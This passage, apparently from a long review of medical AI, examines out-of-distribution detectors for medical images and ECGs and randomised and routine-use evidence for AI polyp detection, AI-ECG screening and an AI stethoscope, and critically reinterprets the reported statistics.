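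With ViM, the hospital would receive 4,830 false warnings and 95 correct ones, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct. Staff would soon ignore the warnings. A stricter threshold would reduce the false warnings but miss more of the unfamiliar images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on everyday photographs, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. Detectors that use the final scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. At that rate, the hospital would catch fewer than 40 of its 100 unfamiliar images and still have 495 false warnings.

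Highest softmax probability was barely better than random at flagging unfamiliar inputs in Gutbrod and colleagues' tests, because a network can be more confident about unfamiliar inputs than familiar ones. When the surgical network labelled an instrument a grasper, its average confidence was 79% in familiar video and 94% in video of robotic surgery on pigs, which showed instruments absent from its training data. The new instruments had features close to those of graspers. Detectors that relied on the network's final scores had an average AUROC of 0.34 on the pig video, so reversing their rankings would have improved their performance.

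ViM's AUROC varied widely around its average. It was 0.98 for the brain scans, 0.81 for surgery and 0.63 for tumours. For tumours, catching 95% of unfamiliar images would have meant also flagging 84% of familiar ones. Even the most extreme inputs were sometimes hard to detect. ViM's AUROC was only 0.55 on pictures of bowel polyps and eye surgery, which count as far-OOD for the gallbladder network.

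MDSEns did much better, but mainly by detecting changes of equipment. It uses both the later layers of the network and the early ones, which respond to simple properties such as edges and colours. Its AUROC was about 0.99 or higher for tumour types that came with a different scanner or laboratory, but 0.72 and 0.74 for two types imaged on the original scanner at the original institution. A detector like this might flag nearly every image after a hospital bought a new scanner, yet miss many tumours of a kind absent from the network's training data. Its sensitivity to equipment could help a hospital monitor its data for drift (see the next section), but the detector is poor protection for an individual patient. Gutbrod and colleagues also set the weight of each layer using examples of unfamiliar images, which a hospital may not have.

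Results on everyday photographs are a poor guide for choosing a hospital's detector. Detectors that use final scores tended to do better on photographs, while those that use features did better on medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less, so the features of familiar images may form tighter groups.

### A third answer for polyps

Ordinary CADx software assigns every polyp, even an SSL, to one of the types it was trained on. *ColonOOD*, by Park, Lee and colleagues, describes a system that can also label a polyp "out-of-distribution". They trained its classifier on 1,100 images of adenomas and 1,050 of hyperplastic polyps, all taken at one hospital under narrow-band light. The unfamiliar test images mostly showed SSLs and other serrated polyps.

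The system combines a familiarity score, calculated from the features, with the classifier's confidence in the more likely polyp type. Each has its own threshold.

| Familiarity | Confidence | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | Out-of-distribution |
| High | Low | Adenoma or hyperplastic, with low confidence |
| High | High | Adenoma or hyperplastic, with high confidence |

Park and colleagues designed the system around how doctors handle each type of polyp. Doctors may discard a hyperplastic polyp without laboratory tests, but adenomas and most of the unfamiliar types need them. The system therefore needs to avoid calling an SSL hyperplastic. If the classifier confidently labels a polyp an adenoma, the system shows the result without checking whether the polyp is unfamiliar. Skipping this check does little harm, because the polyp goes to the laboratory either way.

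In tests on images from four hospitals and two public collections, the system classified polyps with up to 79.7% accuracy and recognised unfamiliar ones with up to 75.5%. These are its best results, so a typical hospital might see lower ones. If the check were right about 75.5% of SSLs and 75.5% of hyperplastic polyps, then among 10 SSLs and 90 hyperplastic polyps, it would flag about 8 SSLs, miss about 2, and wrongly flag about 22 hyperplastic polyps. The 22 unnecessary laboratory tests would reduce the savings from discarding polyps, but the system would still be far safer than the CADx product that misclassified 22 of 23 SSLs.

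### Comparing the outlines of two models

A system can also be designed to detect signs that its answer is wrong, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. Gupta and Singla (2026), in *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*, trained two networks of different designs, a main one and a referee, to outline polyps using the same public image collection. They ran both on 1,223 images from four other collections and measured agreement as the Dice overlap between the two outlines.

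The calculation needs no expert outline, so a hospital could do it during a procedure. Gupta and Singla tested whether low agreement predicted failure, defined as a Dice overlap below 0.5 between the first network's outline and the expert's, and found an AUROC of 0.960. A referee of the same design as the first network, trained separately, reached 0.923. MedSAM, a large general model for medical images, reached only 0.863 despite its very different design. It needs a box around the polyp to start from, and the box came from the first network's outline, so the two models were not independent.

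These scores make the referees look more useful than they are, because they include 177 images on which the first network drew nothing. Every image contained a polyp, so all 177 were failures, but an empty outline can be detected without a referee. Without these images, the AUROC fell to 0.876 for the referee of a different design and, on a slightly different subset, to 0.783 for the one of the same design. The paper's counts imply that, at the threshold it uses, the better referee caught 34 of the 59 failures in which the first network had drawn something, and raised 66 false warnings.

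Real colonoscopy video would be harder, because most frames show no polyp and an empty outline is usually correct. Gupta and Singla set agreement to zero when both outlines are empty, so their system would flag every polyp-free frame that both networks left blank. A developer could count two empty outlines as agreement instead, but then the doctor would get no warning when both networks missed the same polyp. With the same-design referee, both networks missed the same polyp in 130 of the 1,223 images.

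The system can also use the agreement score to choose which outlines to discard. With the same-design referee, discarding the 20% of outlines with the lowest agreement raised average Dice from 0.731 to 0.861. But removing only the 177 empty outlines would have raised it to about 0.855, so the referee added little at this discard rate.

### Rare diseases in biopsies

Pathologists see a few conditions often and many others rarely. LMU Munich's statement *AI in medicine* describes a 2024 study in which Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues tested whether a model could flag the rare ones in stomach and bowel biopsies without having been trained on them. The ten most common findings made up about 90% of cases. The other 10% included 56 diseases, many of them cancers.

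In *Artificial intelligence (AI) capable of identifying uncommon gastrointestinal pathologies*, Xi and colleagues (2026) used 17 million microscope images from 5,423 cases. Their best model had an AUROC of 0.95 for stomach biopsies and 0.91 for colon biopsies, and it also worked with other scanners and at other hospitals. It performed better than ViM did on unfamiliar tumours, perhaps because many rare diseases visibly change the tissue. The model missed some subtle changes.

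Subtle changes matter more if doctors use the system to save time. LMU quotes an estimate that AI could diagnose a quarter to a third of cases automatically, although pathologists would still confirm any disease it identified. If the system wrongly judged a biopsy normal and no pathologist examined it, nobody would correct the mistake.

Detectors also make errors on diseases that are rare in the training data. Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) explain in *MARVEL* that a network learns such diseases poorly and places them near the boundaries between diagnoses. The detector may then reject a rare disease that was in the training data, or accept a disease that was not. Their method combines three classifiers, one favouring common diseases, one favouring rare diseases and one favouring neither, with a fourth component trained to recognise outliers. Compared with earlier methods, it reduced detection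 errors by 36.9% on bowel tissue images and by 8.5% on retinal images. A polyp classifier trained on only a few SSLs might benefit from a similar approach.

### Filters for ECGs

The ECG filters that Ibrahim and colleagues tested in 2025 run before the diagnostic model and separately from it. The best overall was Deep SVDD, a small network that learns to convert every familiar ECG into a list of numbers close to a fixed point c. If g(x) is its output for a new ECG, the score is the squared distance

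|g(x) − c|².

Familiar ECGs include those showing diseases that the diagnostic model was trained to recognize. If a new recording is too different from familiar ECGs, the device rejects it without running the diagnostic model.

The team's 2026 study compared five such filters with the disagreement methods. For each test, the researchers removed one group of heart conditions from the training data and measured how well each method flagged it as unfamiliar. The table gives the best AUROC each approach achieved.

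| Condition removed from training | Best filter | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickened heart muscle | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Conduction faults | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| ST and T wave changes | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Heart attack | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The ST segment and T wave are the parts of the tracing recorded while the heart muscle recovers after each beat. Heart attacks often alter them, but so do thickened muscle and conduction faults. The 2025 study suggests that the filters performed poorly on the last two rows because of this overlap, which meant the training data already contained similar shapes. Measuring disagreement between models worked better for ST and T wave changes, so combining the two approaches might work better than using either alone, but the study did not test this.

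Both studies also tested the filter and diagnostic model together. A decision counted as correct if the system accepted a valid ECG and got every diagnosis right, or if it rejected an ECG with heavy noise or an unfamiliar disease. In the 2025 study, adding the filter raised the share of correct decisions by up to 21.0 percentage points. The best results came from rejecting 20% to 40% of recordings. In the 2026 study, the improvement was 15.0 to 19.4 points.

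The scoring rule guarantees some of this gain. The researchers counted every recording with added noise as invalid, even if the diagnostic model could still read it correctly, so a system that never rejects anything was marked wrong on all of these recordings, about 16.5% of the total. In the 2026 study, the researchers also chose the rejection thresholds from the test results, as the paper acknowledges, so a real device would probably do worse. Even with these advantages, only 62.6% of the system's decisions were correct when heart attacks were the unfamiliar disease, compared with 62.5% for Monte Carlo dropout.

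The filter's clearest advantage is its low energy use, which matters in a battery-powered patch. If the filter uses energy E_f, one run of the diagnostic model uses E_c, and the filter rejects a share r of recordings, the average energy per recording is

E_f + (1 − r) × E_c.

Monte Carlo dropout with K runs uses K × E_c, where E_c is the energy of one run. The paper's totals imply that one run takes about 1.75 millijoules. A system with a filter that uses 1 millijoule and rejects 30% of recordings would use 1 + 0.7 × 1.75, or about 2.2 millijoules per recording on average, compared with 52.5 for Monte Carlo dropout with 30 runs. At their best thresholds, the filter systems used 1.9 to 7.0 millijoules and the ensembles used 8.8 to 17.5.

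A rejection does not show whether the cause is noise or disease. If a loose electrode caused the noise, the patch can record another ten seconds, but a patient with an unfamiliar heart disease needs a doctor to look at the tracing. The 2025 study proposes adding a motion sensor to help distinguish noise from disease.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Li and colleagues argue that most out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors measure the wrong thing. Softmax and energy scores measure a network's confidence in choosing among its known labels, and Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an input's features are. An input can come from outside the training distribution and still look normal on both kinds of measure.

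In one experiment, a network learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and was then tested on dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned features that separate them. Combining feature and confidence methods, as ViM does, cannot recover a difference that the features do not contain. Similarly, training a CADx network on adenomas and hyperplastic polyps does not require it to learn the faint signs that distinguish an SSL.

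These systems can also flag familiar inputs by mistake. Photographs that show several objects are hard to label even when they come from the training distribution. Li and colleagues found that confidence scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A small polyp that looks halfway between an adenoma and a hyperplastic polyp could be wrongly flagged for the same reason.

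They object to ensembles because separately trained models converge on the same solution and disagree less as training data grows, even though unfamiliar inputs remain as common. In a small experiment with images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, a method that estimates this kind of uncertainty became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the training set grew. Gupta and Singla trained their networks on only 700 images, so disagreement between networks might be a less useful warning in commercial polyp software trained on millions of frames.

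Even a system that flagged unfamiliar inputs perfectly would give doctors many warnings they do not need, because a model can still be right about unfamiliar inputs. Shor and colleagues' polyp detector seemed to work on Japanese footage with dye, although that footage was the most unlike its training data. Gutbrod and colleagues' surgical network was very confident when it answered "no instrument" for pictures of bowel polyps. They count this as a failure to detect unfamiliar inputs, but only 10 of the 1,000 pictures contained an instrument, so the answer would nearly always have been right.

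Li and colleagues would rather have models cope with images from a new hospital than flag them, and they show that this aim can conflict with flagging unrelated images. Training a network to be unsure about unrelated images improved detection of such images in most of their tests, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. A polyp detector trained this way might become better at rejecting stomach footage but worse at finding polyps through a new endoscope.

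The objection is weaker when the model cannot give the correct answer. A classifier that can output only "adenoma" or "hyperplastic polyp" must mislabel every SSL, so flagging an SSL as unfamiliar prevents an error. The same is true of an ECG model that was never trained to recognise heart attacks. Ibrahim and colleagues' filters also avoid part of the problem by learning directly from the ECGs instead of using the diagnostic model's features, but they did no better on heart attacks than the disagreement methods.

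Developers can also test whether a warning predicts wrong answers, which is what doctors care about. Gupta and Singla did this for polyp outlines, so a change of endoscope would not count against their method if both networks still outlined the polyp correctly. A hospital comparing products could ask how many wrong answers each warning catches and how many right answers it rejects.

For unfamiliar inputs that developers can foresee, Li and colleagues consider adding an "anything else" category to the model and training it on examples, but their experiment shows the limits of this approach. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters, which are closer to porcupines. In medicine, several likely gaps are already known, such as SSLs, pseudopolyps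 and paced heartbeats, and developers could collect examples of each. Some gaps can be handled without a learned detector, as when Anumana's ECG product rejects recordings made with an incompatible filter setting. General detectors are still needed for conditions nobody thought to list, and those are the hardest to test, because any disease researchers choose for the test is one they have already thought of.

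## Randomised trials and routine use

How much polyp-detection software helps or harms patients depends partly on the doctor, who may find an unfamiliar polyp that the software misses or ignore one that it marks. Tests on stored videos and ECGs cannot measure the doctor's influence. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients, doctors or whole clinics by chance to care with or without the software, so the groups should otherwise be similar, and then compare the diagnoses.

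### Three trials of polyp detection

COLO-DETECT, the British trial of GI Genius, randomly assigned 2,032 people at 12 English hospitals to colonoscopy with or without the software. The team balanced the groups by age, sex, hospital and reason for the examination, according to *Trial protocol for COLO‐DETECT*. About 61% of the participants came for screening. Healio's *AI-based GI Genius boosts adenoma, sessile serrated lesion detection vs. colonoscopy alone* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 56.6% of patients with the software and 48.4% without it. The share of patients in whom they found sessile serrated lesions (SSLs) was also 3 percentage points higher with the software (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.5).

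Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, tested another product, aetherAI Endo, at four Taiwanese hospitals with unusually high adenoma detection rates (ADRs). About 64% of the patients had a positive stool test. The team first tested whether the software was non-inferior, meaning that it lowered the ADR by no more than 10 percentage points. Software that lowered the ADR by several points could therefore have passed. The team then tested whether the software raised the ADR, and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

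The paper left 101 of the 1,457 people assigned out of its analysis, although it describes the analysis as intention-to-treat, which normally means analysing everyone in the group they were assigned to. The trial's rules excluded people with inflammatory bowel disease or previous bowel surgery, as well as patients with a poorly cleaned bowel, whose videos are among the most likely to differ from the software's training data.

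Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026) tested their own software, EndoMind, at five practices in Germany (*Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*). The ten doctors were experienced, and most of their examinations were for screening or follow-up after earlier polyps.

| Trial | People analysed | ADR with software | ADR without | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
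|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLO-DETECT, England | 2,032 | 56.6% | 48.4% | 8.3 (3.9 to 12.7), adjusted |
| Taiwan | 1,356 | 58.5% | 53.3% | 5.2 (−0.1 to 10.5) |
| Germany | 914 | 34.5% | 32.9% | 1.6 (−4.5 to 7.7) |

Only the English trial found a statistically significant rise in ADR, but all three confidence intervals include gains of 3.9 to 7.7 points. The German trial was too small to show whether ADR rose. Its team designed it to detect a gain of 9 points because four early trials had reported gains of 8.8 to 15.2 points. If the true gain were 5 points, a trial of 914 people would detect it only about a third of the time. The team estimates that confirming a difference as small as the one it observed would take more than 6,000 people in each group.

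Pooled results also suggest a moderate gain. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* found that doctors using ENDO-AID detected an adenoma in 26% more patients than doctors without software (95% credible interval 14% to 40%). The increase was 18% for CAD EYE (10% to 26%) and 15% for GI Genius (8% to 22%). These are relative increases, so a 15% rise would take the German practices' ADR from 33% to about 38%.

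Some trials have found no gain. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* found almost the same ADR with and without software, and Lux and colleagues cite a Japanese trial of 1,041 patients in which the ADR was 50.7% with software and 54.5% without. They also cite a pooled analysis of 43 trials that found a higher ADR with software but rated the certainty of its evidence as very low, partly because results varied so much between trials.

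Doctors in all of these trials could tell whether the software was on. A doctor who knows that researchers are testing the software may search harder when it is running, which would exaggerate the benefit. Lux and colleagues cite a study in which doctors took longer and found more adenomas when they knew someone was timing them.

### Mostly small adenomas

The software mainly helps doctors find very small adenomas. In the Taiwan trial, doctors found 0.21 more adenomas per colonoscopy with the software, and about three-quarters of the extra ones were 5 mm or smaller. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.26 per colonoscopy against 0.24). The share of patients with an SSL also hardly changed (4.3% against 4.8%), but each group had only about 30 such patients, so the trial could easily have missed a difference.

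*Effectiveness of the GI Genius Computer-Aided Detection System Versus Standard Colonoscopy* pooled seven trials and found a 12% relative rise in the adenoma detection rate (ADR) with the software. In the three trials that reported advanced adenomas, the share of patients in whom at least one was found was almost the same with and without the software (ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.13). One explanation is that doctors already find most large adenomas unaided.

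Finding more small adenomas also means more follow-up. Under American guidelines, 10.4% of the Taiwanese patients examined with the software would return for another colonoscopy in three to five years, compared with 7.2% of those examined without it. The groups did not clearly differ in how many would need to return after exactly three years, the interval for patients at higher risk. The examination took about 50 seconds longer with the software.

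### The Veterans study

Many studies of routine use have compared a hospital's adenoma detection rate (ADR) before and after it started using the software. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) note in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* that real-world studies have generally failed to show a benefit. The design and size of these studies may partly explain this. A before-and-after study with 1,000 colonoscopies in each period would detect a rise in ADR from 50% to 54% less than half the time. Without a comparison hospital, such a study also cannot separate the software's effect from a change in the patients, the staff or the way doctors work.

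Dominitz and colleagues avoided both problems by studying 334,200 colonoscopies and randomising which American veterans' hospitals received GI Genius. Between October 2022 and February 2023, 42 facilities received it and 97 served as controls. The ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the equipped facilities, a gain of 4.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 4.7). It fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the control facilities, so the gain relative to controls was 4.9 points.

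The adjusted odds ratio was 1.22 (1.15 to 1.28). Odds are the share of patients with an adenoma found divided by the share with none found, so an odds ratio of 1.22 would correspond to a rise in ADR from 51% to about 56%. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes this as a 22% higher likelihood of finding an adenoma, but the relative increase in ADR is about 10%.

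Among doctors whose ADR had been below 40%, 55% reached that level after their facility received the software. At the control facilities, 20% also did, some presumably because an unusually low rate tends to rise again by chance. Without the controls, all of the improvement would have seemed due to the software.

After adjustment, the software did not significantly change the detection of SSLs or cancers. The researchers had no data on polyp size or advanced adenomas, so the extra adenomas could have been mostly tiny, as in Taiwan. Most of the patients were men. The Veterans Health Administration nevertheless decided to buy the software for all its facilities, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year.

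### Why the gain may be smaller in practice

If GI Genius raised the ADR by 12% to 15%, as the pooled trials suggest, a baseline of 51% would rise by about 6 to 8 points. The Veterans facilities gained 4.9, so the gap is fairly small. Several explanations are possible, and a simple formula shows why they are hard to separate:

gain in ADR = m × u × s × a.

Here m is the share of patients whose adenomas the doctor would miss entirely without help, and u is the share of examinations in which the software is on. s is the share of patients in m in whom the software marks an adenoma, and a is the share of those marks that the doctor acts on. If m is 12% and the other three are each 80%, the gain is 6.1 points. Halving any of the four would halve the gain, so we cannot tell from the ADR alone which one has changed.

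A very skilled doctor misses few adenomas, so m is small. The Veterans data count against skill as the main explanation. When the researchers divided doctors into five groups by their original ADR, the gain was similar in every group. Even doctors who started above 65% improved, which surprised Dominitz.

Smaller studies seem to give different results. In Taiwan, the adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 10 percentage points higher with software for doctors who had done fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies, and about 3 points higher for more experienced doctors. But chance could easily explain the gap between these two increases.

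*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after they used the GI Genius software. The seven inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before they had the software and 39.5% with it. The six experienced doctors showed no gain (28.3% before and 26.7% with it). Since the extra polyps doctors find with the software are mostly smaller ones, this measure could have missed much of its benefit.

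Low use could explain the whole gap between the trials and the Veterans study. Trials require doctors to turn the software on, whereas the Veterans study measured only whether it was available. In a survey of 124 doctors there, about 75% said they turned it on for more than 80% of their screening and surveillance examinations. If doctors used it in 80% of all examinations, the overall gain of 4.9 points would mean a gain of 6.1 points (4.9/0.8) in those examinations, which is within the range expected from the trials. However, the study did not record which examinations used the software.

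**Ignored alerts.** Half of the surveyed doctors thought the software gave too many false alerts, which might lead them to dismiss correct ones. The researchers in Seoul suspected that doctors using the less successful of their two systems had done this. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* distinguishes such distrust from automation bias, in which doctors defer to software even when their own judgement is better. The Veterans researchers found no increase in the removal or sampling of harmless tissue, which suggests that doctors rejected most false alerts but does not show how many correct ones they rejected.

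If the software often failed on the veterans' videos, s would be low. The gain was similar for men and women, for different ethnic groups, and for rural and urban patients. This is only weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar inputs, because these patients' bowels may look much alike through a colonoscope. A comparison by endoscope model, bowel cleanliness or type of disease would be more informative.

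The Veterans study therefore shows that limited room for improvement is an unlikely explanation, but it cannot distinguish between the other three. A hospital could distinguish between them by saving the video from a sample of examinations, along with the boxes the software drew. Experts could then count the polyps that the software missed and those that it marked but the doctor did not remove.

### Interval cancers

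An interval cancer is one that a colonoscopy did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next examination is due. Preventing these cancers matters more than raising the adenoma detection rate (ADR), but they are rare and take years to appear.

Muhammad Ali Butt and colleagues compared American health records from before and after AI became common, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026). They matched nearly 1.6 million people examined in 2022–2025 with the same number examined in 2015–2019. Doctors diagnosed cancer 6 to 36 months after colonoscopy in 0.11% of the later group and 0.21% of the earlier one, a relative fall of 47%.

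The study compared an earlier period with a later one, rather than people examined with and without software, so the later group includes many examinations where the doctor may not have used the software. Butt says the results show an association in time, not causation. Hospitals were also running programmes to improve colonoscopy, doctors were paying more attention to their adenoma detection rates, and guidelines on follow-up had changed.

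Shorter follow-up may be an even larger problem. Someone examined in late 2025 could not have completed 36 months of follow-up when the team presented its results in 2026. Suppose the records ended in December 2025, the colonoscopies were spread evenly over the four years, and cancers appeared at a steady rate from month 6 to month 36. The records would include only 56% of the later group's interval cancers, so the rate would appear to fall by 44% even if the true rate had not changed. The researchers may have corrected for this, but the group they followed for cancer was slightly larger than the one they followed for 30 days, so they do not seem to have limited the cancer group to people with complete follow-up.

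The recorded adenoma rates are also oddly low, at 1.8% of the earlier patients and 3.6% of the later ones, compared with about half of the patients in the Veterans study. Most adenomas must be missing from the records, so better recording could explain part of the apparent doubling.

A fall of 47% would also be surprisingly large. Hsu and colleagues cite research in which each extra percentage point of ADR was associated with a 3% lower risk of interval cancer. If that applied to the Veterans study, a gain of 4.9 points would reduce the risk by about 14%, since 0.97^4.9 is 0.86. Even 14% may be optimistic, because the research compared more and less thorough doctors. A thorough doctor may find more of both dangerous and tiny polyps, while the software seems to add mostly tiny ones.

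### Doctors who get used to the software

When software misses an unfamiliar lesion, the patient depends on the doctor to find it. A Polish study suggests that doctors may become worse at this after working with AI. Four centres introduced AI polyp detection at the end of 2021, and the date of each examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after.

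HMP Global's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills in Endoscopists* (2025) reports that the ADR in these unassisted examinations fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% to 22.4%. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

The study did not randomly assign doctors to start using AI, and it had no comparison centres without AI. Adjusting for patients' age and sex would not remove other possible differences between the two periods, such as a heavier workload or a change in the reasons for colonoscopy. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. Doctors may instead have searched less carefully on days without the software, which would be just as bad for those patients but easier to reverse.

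Pedersen and colleagues found no such decline in Norway. After the software was removed, inexperienced doctors detected polyps of at least 5 mm about as often as before it was introduced (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34), and so did experienced doctors (0.93, 0.76 to 1.12). The estimates adjust for differences between doctors but not between patients. The intervals exclude a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. Unlike the Norwegians, who had stopped using AI, the Polish doctors still used it on other days, and only the Polish study counted small adenomas. Three of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase.

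The Taiwanese trial provides another check on whether doctors' unassisted skill declines, because the same doctors examined patients with and without software over almost three years. Their ADR without it was 52.9% in the first half of the trial and 53.7% in the second. A decline in skill should have lowered this rate and made the software's benefit look larger than it was.

Even a moderate decline in a doctor's own sensitivity could matter for lesions unfamiliar to the software. Suppose the software finds half of the lesions of a rare type, and the doctor independently finds 75% and accepts every correct mark the software makes. Together they miss 12.5% of the lesions, but they miss 20% if the doctor's sensitivity falls to 60%. For lesions that the software never recognises, the share missed would rise from 25% to 40%.

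### AI-ECG in ordinary care

EAGLE, the first large trial of an AI-ECG, used the Mayo Clinic's model for low ejection fraction. The researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams to receive the model's results or continue as usual (*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*, 2021). The teams cared for 22,641 adults who were having an ECG anyway. If the result was positive, the doctor received an email suggesting an ultrasound scan. Doctors who neither ordered one nor gave a reason received further emails, according to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*.

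Doctors with the AI diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% in the other group. That is about one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports an odds ratio of 1.32 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.61). The total number of scans was similar in both groups, so the AI seems to have helped doctors choose whom to scan.

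Doctors varied widely in how often they followed the AI's advice. Cardiovascular Business describes "high adopters" as those who ordered a scan at least 64.3% of the time when the AI recommended one. According to the Mayo Clinic, high adopters were twice as likely as low adopters to diagnose a low ejection fraction. This comparison was not randomised. Doctors who scan more patients generally find more disease, and some low adopters may have had patients who were less likely to benefit.

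*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 13,631 inpatients in Taiwan whose doctors were not heart specialists. Patients' record numbers determined whether their doctors saw the AI's alerts. Within 30 days, 1.5% of patients in the alert group were newly diagnosed with low ejection fraction (50% or less), compared with 1.1% of the others. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly diagnoses occurred, was 1.50 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.03).

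| Patients the AI considered high-risk | Doctors saw the alert | Doctors did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 629 | 583 |
| Had an ultrasound scan | 231 (37%) | 248 (43%) |
| Low ejection fraction confirmed | 79 | 50 |
| Share of scans that confirmed it | 34.2% | 20.2% |

Doctors who saw the alerts scanned slightly fewer high-risk patients but found more cases. The same model had assessed both groups, so its accuracy cannot easily explain the difference. The alerts may have led to better choices about whom to scan, since 29.3% of high-risk patients in the alert group saw a heart specialist, against 23.5% in the other group. However, the researchers decided to examine those consultations only after seeing the data.

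About two-thirds of the scans in the alert group showed that the alert was a false alarm. The number of false alarms among all 629 patients is unknown, because 398 never had a scan. Death rates within 30 days were almost equal in the two groups (4.3% and 4.5%). The trial also provides little evidence of how the model would perform at new hospitals, because the researchers tested their own model at a single centre.

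A third trial, at six hospitals in Nigeria, tested an AI-ECG and a digital stethoscope in women who were pregnant or had recently given birth. Everyone in the AI group had an ultrasound scan at the start, which would reveal more weak hearts even if the AI didn't help. Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, pooled this trial with EAGLE and the Taiwanese one and found 36% more diagnoses with AI (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%), or one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened.

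The paper rates the certainty of this finding as high in its text but low in its table. The low rating seems fairer, given the Nigerian study's design and because doctors knew whether they had access to the AI. The paper also gives EAGLE's positive predictive value (PPV) as about 19.5% among people who had a scan. Tsai and colleagues describe the same figure as the share of all AI-positive patients who received a diagnosis. If they are right, the PPV among those scanned was higher.

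The two largest trials show that an AI-ECG can lead to more diagnoses in ordinary care. Neither could show that patients lived longer or felt better, because neither was designed to, according to *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*. Two more trials, AIM ECG-AI and ELEGANT, had not reported results by September 2026.

### An AI stethoscope in British general practice

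EAGLE's software analysed ECGs that doctors were already recording, but TRICORDER, a British trial of an AI stethoscope from Eko Health, required GPs to change how they examined patients. The stethoscope records 15 seconds of heart sounds and a single-view ECG, and three algorithms check for low ejection fraction, atrial fibrillation and valve disease.

Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 96 of 205 general practices to receive an AI-enabled stethoscope, in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*. After 12 months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses was no higher in those practices than in the others (rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

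Low use is an obvious reason. The practices with the device had 701,933 registered patients but recorded only 12,725 examinations with it, so at most 1.8% of patients were examined. The 972 clinicians who used it averaged about 13 examinations each a year. After a year, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* explains that GPs found the device added extra steps and worked poorly with their record systems.

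The team also compared patients examined with the device to similar patients at the other practices. Heart failure diagnoses were 2.33 times as common in the examined patients (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 4.26), atrial fibrillation 3.45 times (2.24 to 5.32) and valve disease 1.92 times (1.09 to 3.40). News reports in 2025 presented these figures as the result of a successful trial, before the randomised comparison was public.

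In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out that this second comparison is not randomised. GPs chose whom to examine with the device, and people with symptoms are more likely to have heart disease. The team tried to match the groups, but could link records for only about half of the examined patients. Patients in the comparison group had to have had a face-to-face appointment, but not necessarily a heart examination.

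Both results could still be true. The wide confidence interval for heart failure suggests that the matched comparison included only about 50 cases, perhaps 35 among examined patients and 15 among their matches. If the remaining examined patients were similar and the device caused the whole difference, it would have led to about 40 extra diagnoses. The practices with the device recorded 1,342 new cases, so this would be a rise of about 3%, too small for the randomised comparison to detect reliably. The trial therefore shows that giving practices the stethoscopes had little effect, but not whether regular use would help.

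A blood test or scan showed that about two-thirds of the people the device flagged for suspected heart failure did not have it. Its positive predictive value was therefore about one-third in people with symptoms, and it would be lower in people without them. The researchers advise against using the device for routine checks.

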